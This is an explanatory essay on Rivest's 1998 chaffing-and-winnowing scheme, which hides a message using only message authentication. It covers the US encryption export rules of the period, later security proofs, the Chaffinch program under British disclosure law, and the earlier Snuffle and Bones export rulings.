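# Rivest's chaffing and winnowing (1998) and export controls on capabilities built from permitted parts

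## What US export law controlled in 1998 and what it left free

In March 1998, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published chaffing and winnowing, a way to keep a message secret without encrypting it in the usual sense. The technique relies only on message authentication, which checks who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. United States law at the time restricted the export of encryption but left authentication almost entirely free, and Rivest offered his technique as an argument against regulating encryption at all. The argument is relevant to any control on a capability that people can build from uncontrolled parts, and governments that restrict AI chips and models now face a version of the same problem. The strength of the argument depends largely on what the export rules covered, and understanding those rules takes a little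 cryptography.

### Secrecy and authentication

Encryption uses a key, a secret string of bits, to transform a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The readable message is called the plaintext, and the scrambled version is called the ciphertext. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share one key. The best-known cipher of this kind in the 1990s was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had introduced in the 1970s. DES has a 56-bit key.

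An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, so key length is a rough measure of an encryption system's strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

A message authentication code (MAC) lets the receiver detect changes to a message but does not hide its contents. The two parties again share a secret key. The sender uses a public procedure to compute a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the message and the tag together. The receiver repeats the computation on the message that arrives. If the tags match, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody altered it. Suppose one bank sends another an order to pay $100 to an account. An eavesdropper can read the order, but if she changes $100 to $10,000, she cannot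 compute the new tag without the key, and the receiving bank rejects the order.

Designers commonly build MACs in one of two ways. The first starts from a one-way hash function, a public function that turns any input into a short fixed-length output and that nobody can feasibly reverse. Mixing a secret key into the input gives a tag that only key-holders can produce. The keyed-hash code HMAC works this way. *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 198* (2002), from the federal standards institute NIST, describes HMAC's purpose as protecting the integrity of information and verifying the sender, with no mention of secrecy.

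Other designers build authentication codes from a block cipher, an algorithm such as DES that scrambles data one block at a time. *New authentication code urged for digital data* (2005), a news item on a later NIST code, explains that the code produces its tag with the same component that scrambles data in an encryption program. An older federal standard, *FIPS 113*, did this with DES, so the same DES chip could provide either secrecy or authentication. Officials who wanted to restrict secrecy but not authentication had to look at what a product let its user do, because a list of algorithms could not separate the two.

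### The encryption control

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled commercial encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as guns and warplanes. On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered its transfer to the Commerce Department, except for items made specifically for military use. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration carried out the order on 30 December with an interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule placed encryption under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and the EAR still applied when Rivest published in 1998.

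The move to another department loosened the controls less than one might expect. Exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applied, and officials decided applications case by case. The bureau wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls".

Commerce's control list covered encryption mainly through two entries, 5A002 for equipment and 5D002 for software. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide to the rules for open-source developers, gives their wording as of the end of 1999. The equipment entry covered anything "designed or modified to use 'cryptography' employing digital techniques to ensure 'information security'". The regulations defined cryptography broadly, as transforming data with a secret parameter to hide its content, prevent undetected changes or prevent unauthorised use. A MAC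 meets that definition, so without an exemption it would have been controlled.

The regulations did not define "encryption", but they defined "encryption software" as programs "that provide capability of encryption functions or confidentiality of information". The words "confidentiality of information" describe a result without specifying a method. This matters for chaffing and winnowing, which Rivest said provided confidentiality without encryption.

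The bureau justified controlling encryption software like hardware on the basis of what the software does. In its 1996 rule, the bureau wrote that exports needed control "because of this functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", whatever ideas the code might also convey. Anybody could export a printed book of encryption source code, but exporting the same code on a diskette required a licence. Putting the code on a website that foreigners could reach also counted as an export, unless the owner took precautions such as checking that each requesting computer was in the United States.

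Several of the usual limits on export control did not apply to encryption:

- Published software is normally outside the EAR, but encryption software stayed inside even when anyone could download it.
- A foreign product with a small enough share of American content normally escapes US control. For encryption there was no minimum share, so one American module could bring a whole foreign product under the rules.
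- Americans also needed a licence to help foreigners develop or manufacture controlled encryption abroad.
- Comparable products on sale in other countries gave an exporter no right to a release. The President had determined that exports could do harm even so.

That last determination needed justification. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a chapter of its 1999 report on foreign-policy controls, cites an industry survey that counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997, compared with 963 American ones. The bureau answered that American encryption was better on the whole, but conceded that few customers checked the quality of the cryptography before buying.

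The control also covered components "specifically designed or modified" for encryption equipment, and software specially designed to use other encryption software. Hecker read the second provision to mean that a program with a connection point made for encryption (later rules call this an open cryptographic interface) counted as encryption software even if it contained no encryption code. A program that called outside routines through a general-purpose connection presumably did not. So the drafters had thought about people assembling encryption from parts, at least where a part was recognisably made for that purpose.

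### Key lengths and key recovery

An exporter in March 1998 could avoid an individual licence by staying under a length limit or by helping the government obtain keys. The main routes under the 1996 rule were these:

| Product | Longest key | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software | 40 bits | One-time review, in as little as seven days |
| Other products without key recovery | 56 bits (DES or equivalent) | Review, plus a plan to build or market key-recovery products; open until 31 December 1998 |
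| Key-recovery products | No limit | Review, plus a key-holding agent acceptable to the bureau |
| Everything else | No fixed limit | Individual licence or licensing arrangement, case by case |

The government had also announced in May 1997 that banks could give customers around the world home-banking software with keys of any length.

Key recovery was the policy of giving law enforcement a way to obtain decryption keys. A qualifying product had to let officials with legal authority recover the plaintext without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Usually an approved agent held the key, or whatever else was needed to unlock the data. For the first two years, the bureau would consider some exports from companies that had not yet named an agent, provided they did so by the end of 1998.

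A manufacturer could sell 56-bit DES abroad immediately if it committed to providing key recovery later. It had to submit a plan setting out the steps it would take to develop, produce or market products with key recovery, and its permission to export lapsed every six months unless it had kept to the plan's milestones. The bureau estimated that writing a plan would take 40 hours.

The Bureau of Export Administration counted 1,753 licence applications for encryption items in fiscal 1998, of which officials approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned 165 without action. Hecker, writing at the end of 1999, described stricter controls. He expected the bureau to refuse many encryption requests as a matter of course, and he concluded that there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code in electronic form. Both accounts can be true, because the approval figures cover only the applications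 that companies thought worth filing. They leave out products that companies never tried to sell abroad or that they weakened first. Netscape, for example, offered an international edition of its web browser with 40-bit keys and a domestic edition with 128-bit keys.

### The exemption for authentication

The State Department began releasing authentication and access-control products from its controls in 1989, and it wrote an exception for them into the munitions list in 1992. The Commerce rules had one too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) quotes the exemption to assure exporters that it still held. It covers equipment that computes a MAC "or similar result" so that users can check that nobody has altered a text, or so that a system can authenticate its users. The equipment qualifies only if it "does not allow for encryption of data, text or other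 media", apart from whatever encryption the authentication itself needs.

That quotation dates from almost two years after Rivest's paper, but the exemption was not new in 2000. The bureau wrote that such equipment "continues to be excluded", and Hecker gives the same words from the regulations in force in December 1999. The main amendment in between, published in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, revised only the licence-requirements part of the equipment and software entries. The wording in March 1998 was very probably the same or close to it.

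The exemption extended to software because the software entry excluded programs that provide the functions of exempt equipment. Hecker says this settles the matter "presumably" and "in principle", and the text supports about that much confidence. Exempt items still faced some controls. By 2000, MAC equipment had its own, less restricted category, 5A992, and embargoes on particular countries still applied.

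Authentication was exempt because the controls were meant to preserve the government's access to information. The government feared that encryption would conceal the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers, and a MAC does not conceal the message it authenticates. Banks also had a pressing need for MACs, since a forged payment order threatens them more directly than one that an outsider reads. The DES-based code in *FIPS 113* matched both the banking industry's standard for message authentication and the Treasury's policy on electronic funds transfer. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department later ran the encryption controls, approved that federal standard. Software makers similarly used authentication to check passwords and verify that files had arrived intact.

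Key recovery policy also did not cover keys used only to authenticate messages. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 rule, the recovery agent had to safeguard keys and other material "required to decrypt ciphertext", and authentication keys decrypt nothing. A government also had good reason not to collect them. Anyone who holds a MAC key can forge messages as well as check them, so official possession of such keys would have cast doubt on every payment order they protected.

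### The rules after March 1998

Within two years most of this structure was gone.

- On 16 September 1998 Vice President Gore announced a relaxation, and the rule of 31 December carried it out. Companies could now export 56-bit products after a technical review with no key-recovery plan. They could also send products of any key length to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and, in listed countries, to insurers, health-care bodies and online merchants. The Federal Register text kept encryption chips, toolkits and linkable modules out of the 56-bit exception.
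- On 6 May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to post encryption source code online, and held that the control on his program was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. The Commerce Department told exporters that a stay had suspended the decision and that the rules still applied.
- On 16 September 1999 the White House announced a new policy of technical review before sale, reporting after export, and government review of strong encryption going to foreign governments.
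- On 14 January 2000 the implementing rule appeared in the Federal Register (2000). Companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government users, and retail products to any user, generally after a review. Publicly available source code free of licensing fees needed only a notice to the bureau. Seven embargoed countries remained off limits.

The US still controls encryption exports in 2026, though for most products the control amounts to paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that now administers the EAR, sets the terms of the main licence exception in *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. Exporters can classify many ordinary products themselves and report them, and mass-market products are then free of the special encryption controls. Exporters must send BIS a classification request, and generally wait 30 days, for cryptographic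 chips, libraries and toolkits outside the mass market and for any proprietary or unpublished cryptography. The terms are tighter for high-capacity network equipment, source code that is not public and products whose cryptography the user can easily change, especially when the buyer is a government outside a list of favoured countries. The exception covers products with an open cryptographic interface only for users located or headquartered in those countries. It is unavailable for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

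US export law still leaves authentication outside its main encryption control. By 2001 that control, in the *Commerce Control List*, had changed to start above 56 bits for shared-key ciphers and 512 bits for RSA, a widely used public-key method, and to exclude authentication and digital signatures. Current BIS guidance also excludes a product from the control if its cryptography only performs authentication or a few other listed functions. The guidance defines authentication to include verifying "the origin or content of a message". For access control, the definition excludes encrypting files or text, except to protect passwords, PINs and similar data.

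## How chaffing and winnowing hides a message

Chaffing and winnowing needs only a MAC and a supply of random numbers. The sender attaches a valid MAC to each piece of a message. Someone then mixes in decoy pieces with random, and therefore wrong, MACs. Only a person with the MAC key can tell the real pieces from the decoys. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest, 1998) calls the real pieces wheat and the decoys chaff, after the way farmers separate grain from husks.

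### Alice's message, step by step

In Rivest's example, Alice wants to tell Bob to meet her at 7PM. They already share a secret MAC key. The message goes through five steps:

1. Alice's software splits the message into packets.
2. It gives each packet a serial number, so that Bob can put the packets in order and notice if one is missing.
3. It computes a MAC from the serial number, the contents and the secret key, and attaches the MAC to the packet.
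4. Someone adds at least one chaff packet for each serial number, with believable contents and a random number in place of the MAC.
5. Bob's software recomputes the MAC of every packet that arrives and discards the packets that fail.

After the fourth step there are eight packets. They travel in random order, or sorted by number and contents, and none is labeled as wheat or chaff.

| Serial number | Wheat | Valid MAC | Chaff | Random MAC |
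|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hi Bob | 465231 | Hi Larry | 532105 |
| 2 | Meet me at | 782290 | I'll call you at | 793122 |
| 3 | 7PM | 344287 | 6PM | 891231 |
| 4 | Love-Alice | 312265 | Yours-Susan | 553419 |

Bob needs no special software for the last step, winnowing, because receivers that use MACs already discard packets that fail the check. A chaff packet could pass by accident, but with 64-bit MACs the chance is about one in 10¹⁹.

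### One bit at a time

The eight packets above hide very little. An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot check the MACs, but she can read every packet. Taking one packet from each pair gives her 16 possible messages, all about a meeting or a call at 6 or 7 in the evening. If she knows who is writing, she can rule out "Yours-Susan". In a longer message, she can also choose whichever packet best fits the ones she has already chosen. Clayton and Danezis (2002) call this attack obvious in *Chaffinch*. Random gibberish makes even worse chaff, because anyone can tell it from English.

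Rivest's remedy was to put a single bit in each packet. Each serial number then has one packet containing 0 and one containing 1. Every 1,000-bit message produces 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones with the same serial numbers, and only the MACs differ between messages. Eve can therefore learn only the message's length from the contents.

Chaffing requires more of a MAC than authentication does. An authentication MAC must be hard to forge, but it can safely reveal something about data that the packet shows openly anyway. For chaffing, valid MACs must also look random to anyone without the key, so the MAC must be a pseudorandom function. Rivest gave the example of a deliberately bad MAC that appends the last bit of the input to the output of HMAC. This MAC is as hard to forge as HMAC, but with one-bit packets, the last bit of every valid MAC would match the packet's contents, while the last bit of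 a random MAC would match only half the time. Eve could identify about half the chaff without the key and so read about half the message.

Secrecy also requires that Alice never reuse a serial number with the same key. Suppose she numbers the bits of every message from 1 and keeps the same key. The valid MAC for a 0 in position 5 is then the same each time, whereas chaff gets a fresh random MAC. If two messages both have a 0 in position 5, Eve sees the same MAC twice and knows that it is valid. Among any three messages, at least two have the same bit at each position, so she can read all three.

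Viktor Dukhovni (1998) pointed out this problem on a cryptography mailing list within days of the paper's release, and Michael Paul Johnson (1998) replied that mixing fresh random data into the packets would fix it. In *The Security of Chaffing and Winnowing* (2000), the cryptographers Bellare and Boldyreva used a counter that keeps running from one message to the next. A 32-bit counter lasts for about 4.3 billion message bits, or some 540 megabytes. Alice and Bob must then change the key, because the scheme is insecure once the counter restarts. Random values can replace the counter, but they give a weaker guarantee because two of them will sometimes match.

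### Adding the chaff without a key

A chaff packet needs a wrong MAC, which anyone can produce by picking a random number. In Rivest's example, Alice sends Bob authenticated packets, each containing a single bit because of a bug in her software. Neither of them wants secrecy. The packets pass through the computer of Alice's internet provider, Charles. For each packet, Charles's computer makes another with the same serial number, the opposite bit and a random MAC, and sends both on. After that, only Bob can read the message, although Charles has no key and neither Alice nor Bob has changed anything. Anyone who taps the line between Alice and Charles can still read the message.

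Charles may not have to make chaff. If he sends Alice's packets to Bob over a satellite link together with David's packets to Elaine, each stream can serve as chaff for the other. Bob discards David's packets and Elaine discards Alice's. With exactly two streams, though, each pair can read the other's messages by keeping the packets it would normally discard. Bill Stewart (1998) added that the arrangement scales badly. Nobody in the middle can tell whose packets are whose, so every receiver has to get all the traffic.

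Mark Tillotson (1998) doubted that anyone could provide good secrecy by accident in this way. Charles would have to match chaff to wheat packet by packet, or the timing would reveal which packets were wheat, and he would need a cryptographically strong source of random numbers for the false MACs. The scenario does show that the person who adds the chaff needs no key, but it is less convincing as an example of unintended secrecy.

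Ordinary digital signatures could not replace the MACs, because anyone can verify them and so anyone could winnow. Rivest suggested using signatures that only chosen recipients can verify. *Anamorphic Signatures* (Kutylowski, Persiano and colleagues, 2023) later addressed the general problem of using signatures to keep secrets from a ruler who permits only authentication.

### The cost of one-bit packets

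Each packet holds one bit, a p-bit serial number and an l-bit MAC, and Alice sends two packets for each message bit. A message of m bits becomes 2m(1 + p + l) bits. With Rivest's sizes, a 32-bit serial number and a 64-bit MAC, Alice sends 194 bits for every bit of message, so a 10-kilobyte email grows to almost 2 megabytes.

If the network delivers packets in order, Alice and Bob can count them instead of sending serial numbers, which reduces the overhead to 130 bits per message bit. Stewart argued that a 32-bit or even a 16-bit MAC might be enough, since it only has to separate wheat from chaff. With a 16-bit MAC and no serial numbers, Alice sends 34 bits per message bit. But one chaff packet in 65,536 would then pass the check, so a 10-kilobyte email would on average leave Bob with about one position where both 0 and 1 looked valid.

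Bellare and Boldyreva report two methods that save more bandwidth, both suggested by the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher. In the first, Alice sends one packet per bit, choosing at random between the wheat and the chaff, and Bob flips the bit if the MAC fails. This halves the amount of data sent. In the second, Alice computes a MAC for each byte and sends only the MAC, and Bob tries the 256 possible bytes until one matches. With a 64-bit MAC per byte, she sends 8 bits per message bit.

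These savings remove much of what made the scheme interesting. To flip bits, Bob's software has to use packets that an ordinary receiver would discard. If Alice sends only MACs, she sends no chaff and no readable message. Tillotson had already argued in May 1998 that the MACs carry the message anyway, since Bob can test each one against 0 and 1, and that the chaff only obscures a readable copy sent alongside.

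### The proof for one-bit packets

To settle which variations still count as chaffing and winnowing, Bellare and Boldyreva wrote a formal definition. At its centre is an ordinary authentication channel, which attaches MACs at Alice's end and drops invalid packets at Bob's. Three algorithms surround the channel:

- *MakeWheat* turns the message into pieces for the channel to authenticate.
- *AddChaff* inserts decoys among the authenticated packets. This is Charles's job.
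- *Recover* rebuilds the message from the pieces that the channel lets through.

None of the three algorithms uses a key. Only the channel does, and only to make and check MACs.

To test security, Bellare and Boldyreva treated the whole arrangement as an encryption scheme and applied a standard they call find-then-guess. Eve can have the scheme encrypt any messages she chooses. She then picks two messages of equal length, receives the packets for one of them, and guesses which message they carry. Her advantage measures how much better she does than random guessing.

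They proved that Eve's advantage against the one-bit scheme is at most twice the advantage that an attacker with similar resources could have in telling the MAC from a truly random function. If Alice used a random function in place of the MAC, each wheat packet would get a fresh random tag, just as each chaff packet does, because the counter never repeats. The packets would then look alike whichever message Alice sent, and Eve could only guess. If Eve does better than that against the real MAC, her success can be used to tell the MAC from a random function. A MAC is good for this purpose if nobody can feasibly do so.

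One-bit chaffing can provide secrecy as good as that of standard encryption, because its security proof rests on the same assumption as the proofs for popular ways of encrypting with a block cipher. The proof does not cover an attacker who tampers with the packets. For example, Eve could delete the packet containing 0 at position 5. If Bob then asks Alice to resend something, Eve learns that the bit was 0.

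### Scattering chaff among scrambled blocks

The version of the paper that McLellan posted to the mailing list on 22 March (*Rivest's Wheat & Chaff*, 1998) contained only the one-bit scheme. Three days later, Rivest announced a revision that allowed large packets, in a message that Perry Metzger (1998) forwarded to the list.

Large packets are a problem only if Eve can recognise what is in them, so in the revised scheme Alice first scrambles the message with an all-or-nothing transform. The transform uses no secret key, and anyone who has every block of the output can reverse it, but anyone missing even one block can recover nothing useful. Rivest had introduced the idea in 1997, in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform*, to strengthen short keys, including the 40-bit keys that export rules imposed. An attacker can normally test a key by decrypting a single block, but if an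 eight-megabyte message has been transformed, the attacker must decrypt the whole file for each key. This multiplies the work by about a million, which makes a 40-bit key about as hard to break as a 60-bit one.

Rivest's own version, the package transform, uses XOR, an operation that combines two strings of bits. XORing the result with one of the strings recovers the other.

1. Alice's software picks a random key, K′. It XORs the first message block with the encryption of the number 1 under K′, the second with the encryption of 2, and so on.
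2. It computes a short digest of each scrambled block, using a cipher with a fixed key that everyone knows.
3. It XORs K′ with all the digests and adds the result as a final block.

Anyone with all the blocks can recompute the digests, recover K′ and unscramble the message. If one block is missing, both K′ and the message stay hidden.

Alice then cuts the output into blocks of, say, 1,024 bits and attaches a MAC to each. Charles scatters random blocks with random MACs among them. To read the message, Eve has to pick out all the wheat blocks and no chaff. With 128 blocks of each, there are "256 choose 128" possible selections, or about 2²⁵². Crowley's *Thoughts on Rivest's "Chaffing and Winnowing"* (1998) proposed a similar design in which each of 128 wheat blocks is paired with a chaff block, so Eve knows to take one from each pair. That leaves 2¹²⁸ selections, which is still far too many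 to try.

The amount of chaff also does not have to grow with the message. Adding 128 chaff blocks to a message of one million bits brings the total to about 1.2 million bits.

An all-or-nothing transform is supposed to make each of Eve's trials take a lot of computation, but Clayton and Danezis found that the package transform does this badly. A block's digest depends only on the block and its position, so Eve can reuse digests from earlier trials. If she swaps one block for another, she may need only one new encryption to find the new candidate for K′. They proposed making every digest depend on a hash of all the selected blocks, so that she has to recompute them all for each trial. With 128 blocks, however, the shortcut cuts Eve's work by a factor of roughly 128 (2⁷), and she still has about 2²⁵² selections to try.

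They also built a program, Chaffinch, with a different all-or-nothing transform. It cuts messages into four-byte sections and replaces the 64-bit MAC with a 10-bit marker from a keyed stream of random-looking bits. About one chaff section in 1,000 has the right marker by chance, so the receiver tries different combinations, 41 on average, until a hash inside the message confirms the right one. A four-kilobyte block of text takes up 10.5 kilobytes. The same block can carry further messages under other keys, and each message serves as chaff for the others.

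### A counterexample and its repair

Bellare and Boldyreva showed that an all-or-nothing transform does not by itself make scattering secure. Suppose every block the transform produces begins with ten zero bits. The transform can still satisfy Rivest's definition, because the zeros reveal nothing about the message. But chaff blocks are random, so only about one in 1,024 begins with ten zeros. Eve can keep the blocks that do, reverse the transform and read the message without checking any MACs.

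The example is artificial and does not break the package transform, but it exposes a gap in the reasoning behind the scheme. The definition of an all-or-nothing transform covers an attacker who is missing a block, whereas Eve has every block but does not know which ones are real. A stricter definition by the cryptographer Boyko rules out the zeros, but it also covers only an attacker who is missing a block. Bellare and Boldyreva could neither prove the scheme secure under Boyko's definition nor find an attack.

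They could prove security for one particular transform, optimal asymmetric encryption padding (OAEP), which Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed to prepare messages for RSA encryption. OAEP uses a random seed r and two public functions, G and H, that behave like hash functions. For a message M it computes two strings:

- y = G(r) XOR M
- w = H(y) XOR r

The output is w followed by y. To reverse it, the receiver needs all of y to compute H(y), which gives r and then M. With OAEP, Eve's chance of success shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of possible selections, as Rivest had expected, if the seed is long enough and the MAC is a pseudorandom function. The proof treats G and H as perfectly random functions, a common idealisation in cryptography that no real hash function fully meets.

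### Chaffing only the first block

Bellare and Boldyreva also gave a simpler scheme that avoids the mismatch. Alice applies an all-or-nothing transform, sends the first block of the output with the one-bit scheme, and sends the rest openly in one large packet. Eve is now missing a block, so the transform protects the message as its definition describes. The proof works for any transform that meets a fairly weak version of that definition, and it needs idealised hash functions only if the transform does. The large packet's MAC adds nothing to secrecy, and Bellare and Boldyreva included it only so that the scheme would fit their definition of chaffing and winnowing.

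For a one-megabit message with a 128-bit first block, chaffing only that block bit by bit takes 128 × 194 = 24,832 bits. The remaining million bits and their 64-bit MAC bring the total to about 1.02 million bits. Chaffing the whole message bit by bit would take 194 million.

Rivest described this method, without a proof, in an email of 12 May 1998 that Thompson (1998) forwarded to a mailing list in *Chaffing question*. Bellare and Boldyreva, in a January 2000 draft, still called it surprising that nobody had suggested the method earlier. Rivest applied the package transform to a 10-kilobyte email, chaffed 128 one-bit packets and left the rest in a single block, for a total of about 12.3 kilobytes. In this form the scheme is only slightly less efficient than conventional encryption and resembles it more closely, because a public procedure scrambles the bulk of the message and the chaff has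 to hide only 128 bits, the length of an ordinary encryption key.

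## Whether the scheme escaped the export rules, and earlier encryption built from exportable parts

Rivest argued that nobody in his example does anything the law restricts. Alice only authenticates her packets, and Rivest noted that authentication software was automatically approved for export. Charles adds chaff without a key, and Bob's software discards it as usual.

Key recovery then doesn't help, because the only key is for authentication. The police could tap the line between Alice and Charles, where the message is still readable, but Rivest put those two in the same building and supposed they might be friends, so a tap would be hard to hide. Otherwise, officials would have to demand the MAC key, which would also let them forge messages. Rivest thought this far more dangerous than access to private mail, because someone who can forge commands can take over the computers that run power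 systems or air traffic control.

He also described how an official could frame innocent people. In his example, Alice and Bob authenticate their packets but don't want secrecy. A dishonest agent adds chaff to the packets and shows them to a judge as grounds for demanding the key, or prosecutes the pair under a law against encryption. Alice and Bob can hardly defend themselves, because the packets look the same as they would if the pair had arranged the chaffing. Rivest concluded that nobody could draft a reasonable law restricting encryption or confidentiality.

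The framing example is a good objection to a law against using encryption, which the United States did not have. It is a weaker objection to an export control, which depends on what a product is designed to do. If a company sells ordinary MAC software and a stranger later adds chaff, the software does not become an encryption product.

The government agreed with Rivest about authentication keys. Reinsch (1998), the Under Secretary of Commerce who ran the Bureau of Export Administration, said in a speech that December that spare copies of such keys would undermine confidence in authentication. Defendants could also cite the government's access to cast doubt on evidence. But officials who did not want the keys could still restrict the software that adds chaff. John Denker, a researcher at AT&T, made this point in a 1998 review, which he later reposted in *NYT article on steganography* (Denker,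 2001). He called the claim that chaffing is not encryption "highly debatable" and wrote that the authorities could simply add chaffing to the operations they banned.

### The scheme under the 1998 rules

The exemption for MAC equipment applied only if the equipment did "not allow for encryption of data", and the regulations defined cryptography to include hiding information with a secret parameter. A single program that authenticated one-bit packets and added the chaff would have used a secret MAC key to hide a message, so it would very probably have needed a licence.

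An exporter could have strengthened its case by splitting the program into separate authentication and chaffing programs. Ordinary MAC software stays exempt whatever Charles does with its output. A version that sends one bit per packet is harder to defend, since nobody would choose that format for authentication alone. The chaffing program is the hardest to classify. It uses no secret parameter, so by itself it was not cryptography under the regulations. But it has little use except confidentiality, and officials could have called it software specially designed for use with encryption software. Rivest's argument is strongest for the satellite link, where Charles only mixes two customers' traffic and nobody exports a chaffing program.

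In May 1998 a programmer, Mark Rosen (1998), told a mailing list that he had "just been notified" that chaffing and winnowing violated the export regulations, but did not say by whom. He quoted the control on equipment and the MAC exemption, and added that the package transform alone would be exempt as a fixed coding technique. Stephen Zander objected that Rivest was only obscuring the message very well, and wanted someone with the money and time to take the question to court. Rosen answered that the method made no difference under the rules. He also guessed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had known of the technique and helped to write rules that covered it. He asked whether any lawyer could give a more definite answer.

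No published ruling on the scheme by the bureau or a court has been found, so Rosen's notification remains unconfirmed. His reading of the rules is convincing for a complete product but less so for the separate parts.

In *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy* (New York Times, 22 March), Markoff (1998) reported that Rivest expected his system to circumvent the export restrictions, but that other cryptographers doubted whether it could. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International was not certain the idea was practical, but thought it would make trouble for the Justice Department if it worked. Rivest told Markoff that he had published it "to stimulate debate".

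Part of the disagreement was over the word "encryption". Bellare and Boldyreva explained that cryptographers use it for any mechanism whose goal is privacy, and in that sense the MAC key is a decryption key because it recovers the message. In policy discussions, they wrote, the word seemed to mean certain mechanisms, though it was unclear which, and they took this to be part of Rivest's point. Rivest accepted that his scheme was encryption if the term covered every technique for confidentiality. But he argued that this definition missed what was new, since neither adding MACs nor adding chaff is encryption, and a stranger can add the chaff.

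The export rules were closer to the cryptographers' usage than this contrast suggests, because they referred to confidentiality as well as encryption. Bellare and Boldyreva also argued that if one scheme that fits their formal definition is legal, all of them are. Officials therefore had a good reason not to approve even the inefficient one-bit scheme, because by that argument they would also have had to allow the efficient version that chaffs only the first block.

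### Chaffinch and the British law on keys

In Britain the legal problem was disclosure. When Clayton and Danezis described their program Chaffinch in 2002, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 was not yet in force. It lets the authorities order someone to put a protected message into intelligible form, and refusing is punishable by up to two years in prison. Someone who receives an order can usually comply by handing over the plaintext. In special circumstances the authorities can demand the key itself, unless it is a signature key.

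Clayton and Danezis designed Chaffinch so that its users could claim that protection. They rejected Rivest's package transform partly because it contains a random key, K′, which a court might take for an encryption key. Their replacement adapts the BEAR cipher to run without a key, and they expected the lack of a key to impress a jury. It still needs a random number to make each message different, and they admitted that a court might see that number as a key too.

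A user who receives an order hands over an innocuous cover message and its random number. The authorities can then rebuild the scrambled sections and find them in the transmission, which confirms the text without revealing the key. The same transmission may contain up to fifteen other hidden messages. Concealing them would be illegal, but the authorities could not show they existed.

Clayton and Danezis did not rely on winning in court, because they thought a judge might regard the keyed stream that marks the sections as effectively encryption. That objection is strong because the marks do not depend on what the sections contain. A mark identifies a section as wheat but, unlike a signature or a MAC, cannot reveal that someone has changed the section. If the legal argument failed, the user would surrender the cover message's key and deny having any others.

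The British Act also weakens Rivest's claim that the police would have to seek authentication keys, since an order to produce plaintext applies however the message was hidden. His argument still holds for secret access, because the target of such an order knows about it. US officials wanted key recovery so that they could read messages without the user's knowledge.

### Snuffle: encryption from a hash function

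Six years before Rivest's paper, the State Department ruled on a program that also built secrecy from an exportable part. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had heard that the government restricted encryption but let people export one-way hash functions. In *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein*, a 1996 statement for his lawsuit, he recalls that this struck him as silly. He wrote Snuffle, a tiny program that converts a one-way hash function into an encryption system.

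A hash function can be used to encrypt messages. Hashing a secret key together with the number 1, then 2, and so on gives a series of strings that look random to anyone without the key. The sender XORs the message with those strings to hide it, and the receiver repeats the operation to read it. Bernstein's Snuffle contained no cryptographic code. The user had to insert a hash function, and the encryption was as strong as that function. Xerox freely exported the one that Bernstein used.

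On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the program Snuffle and a paper about it. Robinson (1992), the director of the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, replied in August that Bernstein did need one. Robinson classified Snuffle as a defense article because it was a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" and not part of a finished product. He wrote that a commercial program incorporating Snuffle might escape State Department control but would need its own ruling.

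Bernstein then tried to find out which part of Snuffle the government was controlling. In July 1993 he submitted five requests, one each for a mathematical description, two sets of instructions, the encryption program and the decryption program. The department classified all five items as defense articles that October. After he sued in 1995, the department wrote that the mathematical description appeared not to be controlled. His suit became the free-speech case that the Ninth Circuit decided in 1999.

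The Snuffle ruling counts against Rivest's claim. Officials controlled the export of Snuffle even though, like a chaffing program, it got all its secrecy from a component that companies could already export. The comparison is imperfect, because the ruling came under the older munitions rules and because Snuffle openly encrypted messages with a key, while a chaffing program never handles a key.

### Bones: encryption removed and replaced

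Kerberos, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets computers on a network verify who their users are. It did this with DES routines that could also keep messages secret. In June 1989 a subscriber to the Kerberos mailing list reported that an NSA official had announced easier export for cryptography used only for authentication, however strong. Saltzer (1989), in *Change in Export Rules*, explained that this did not help much because MIT could hide the DES routines from everything except the authentication code in a compiled product, but anyone with the source code could call them for any purpose.

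Saltzer also passed on a suggestion from Li Gong at Cambridge to redesign Kerberos so that it used DES in one direction only and left out the decryption routine. That might have met the new policy, but the capability to hide a message would have remained, because a cipher can do this while running in only one direction, as it does in Rivest's package transform.

John Kohl (1994), who worked at MIT for the computer company Digital, was more cautious. He made an exportable version called Bones by removing the DES routines and every call to them. He wanted to be certain that the State Department would release it, and the department did. Bones was much weaker because it just sent a password, as Derek Atkins (1996) confirmed, instead of building a cryptographic proof of the user's identity as the domestic version did. Nobody had tested whether leaving in the calls alone would have kept the program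 under export control, and Kohl still did not know in 1999.

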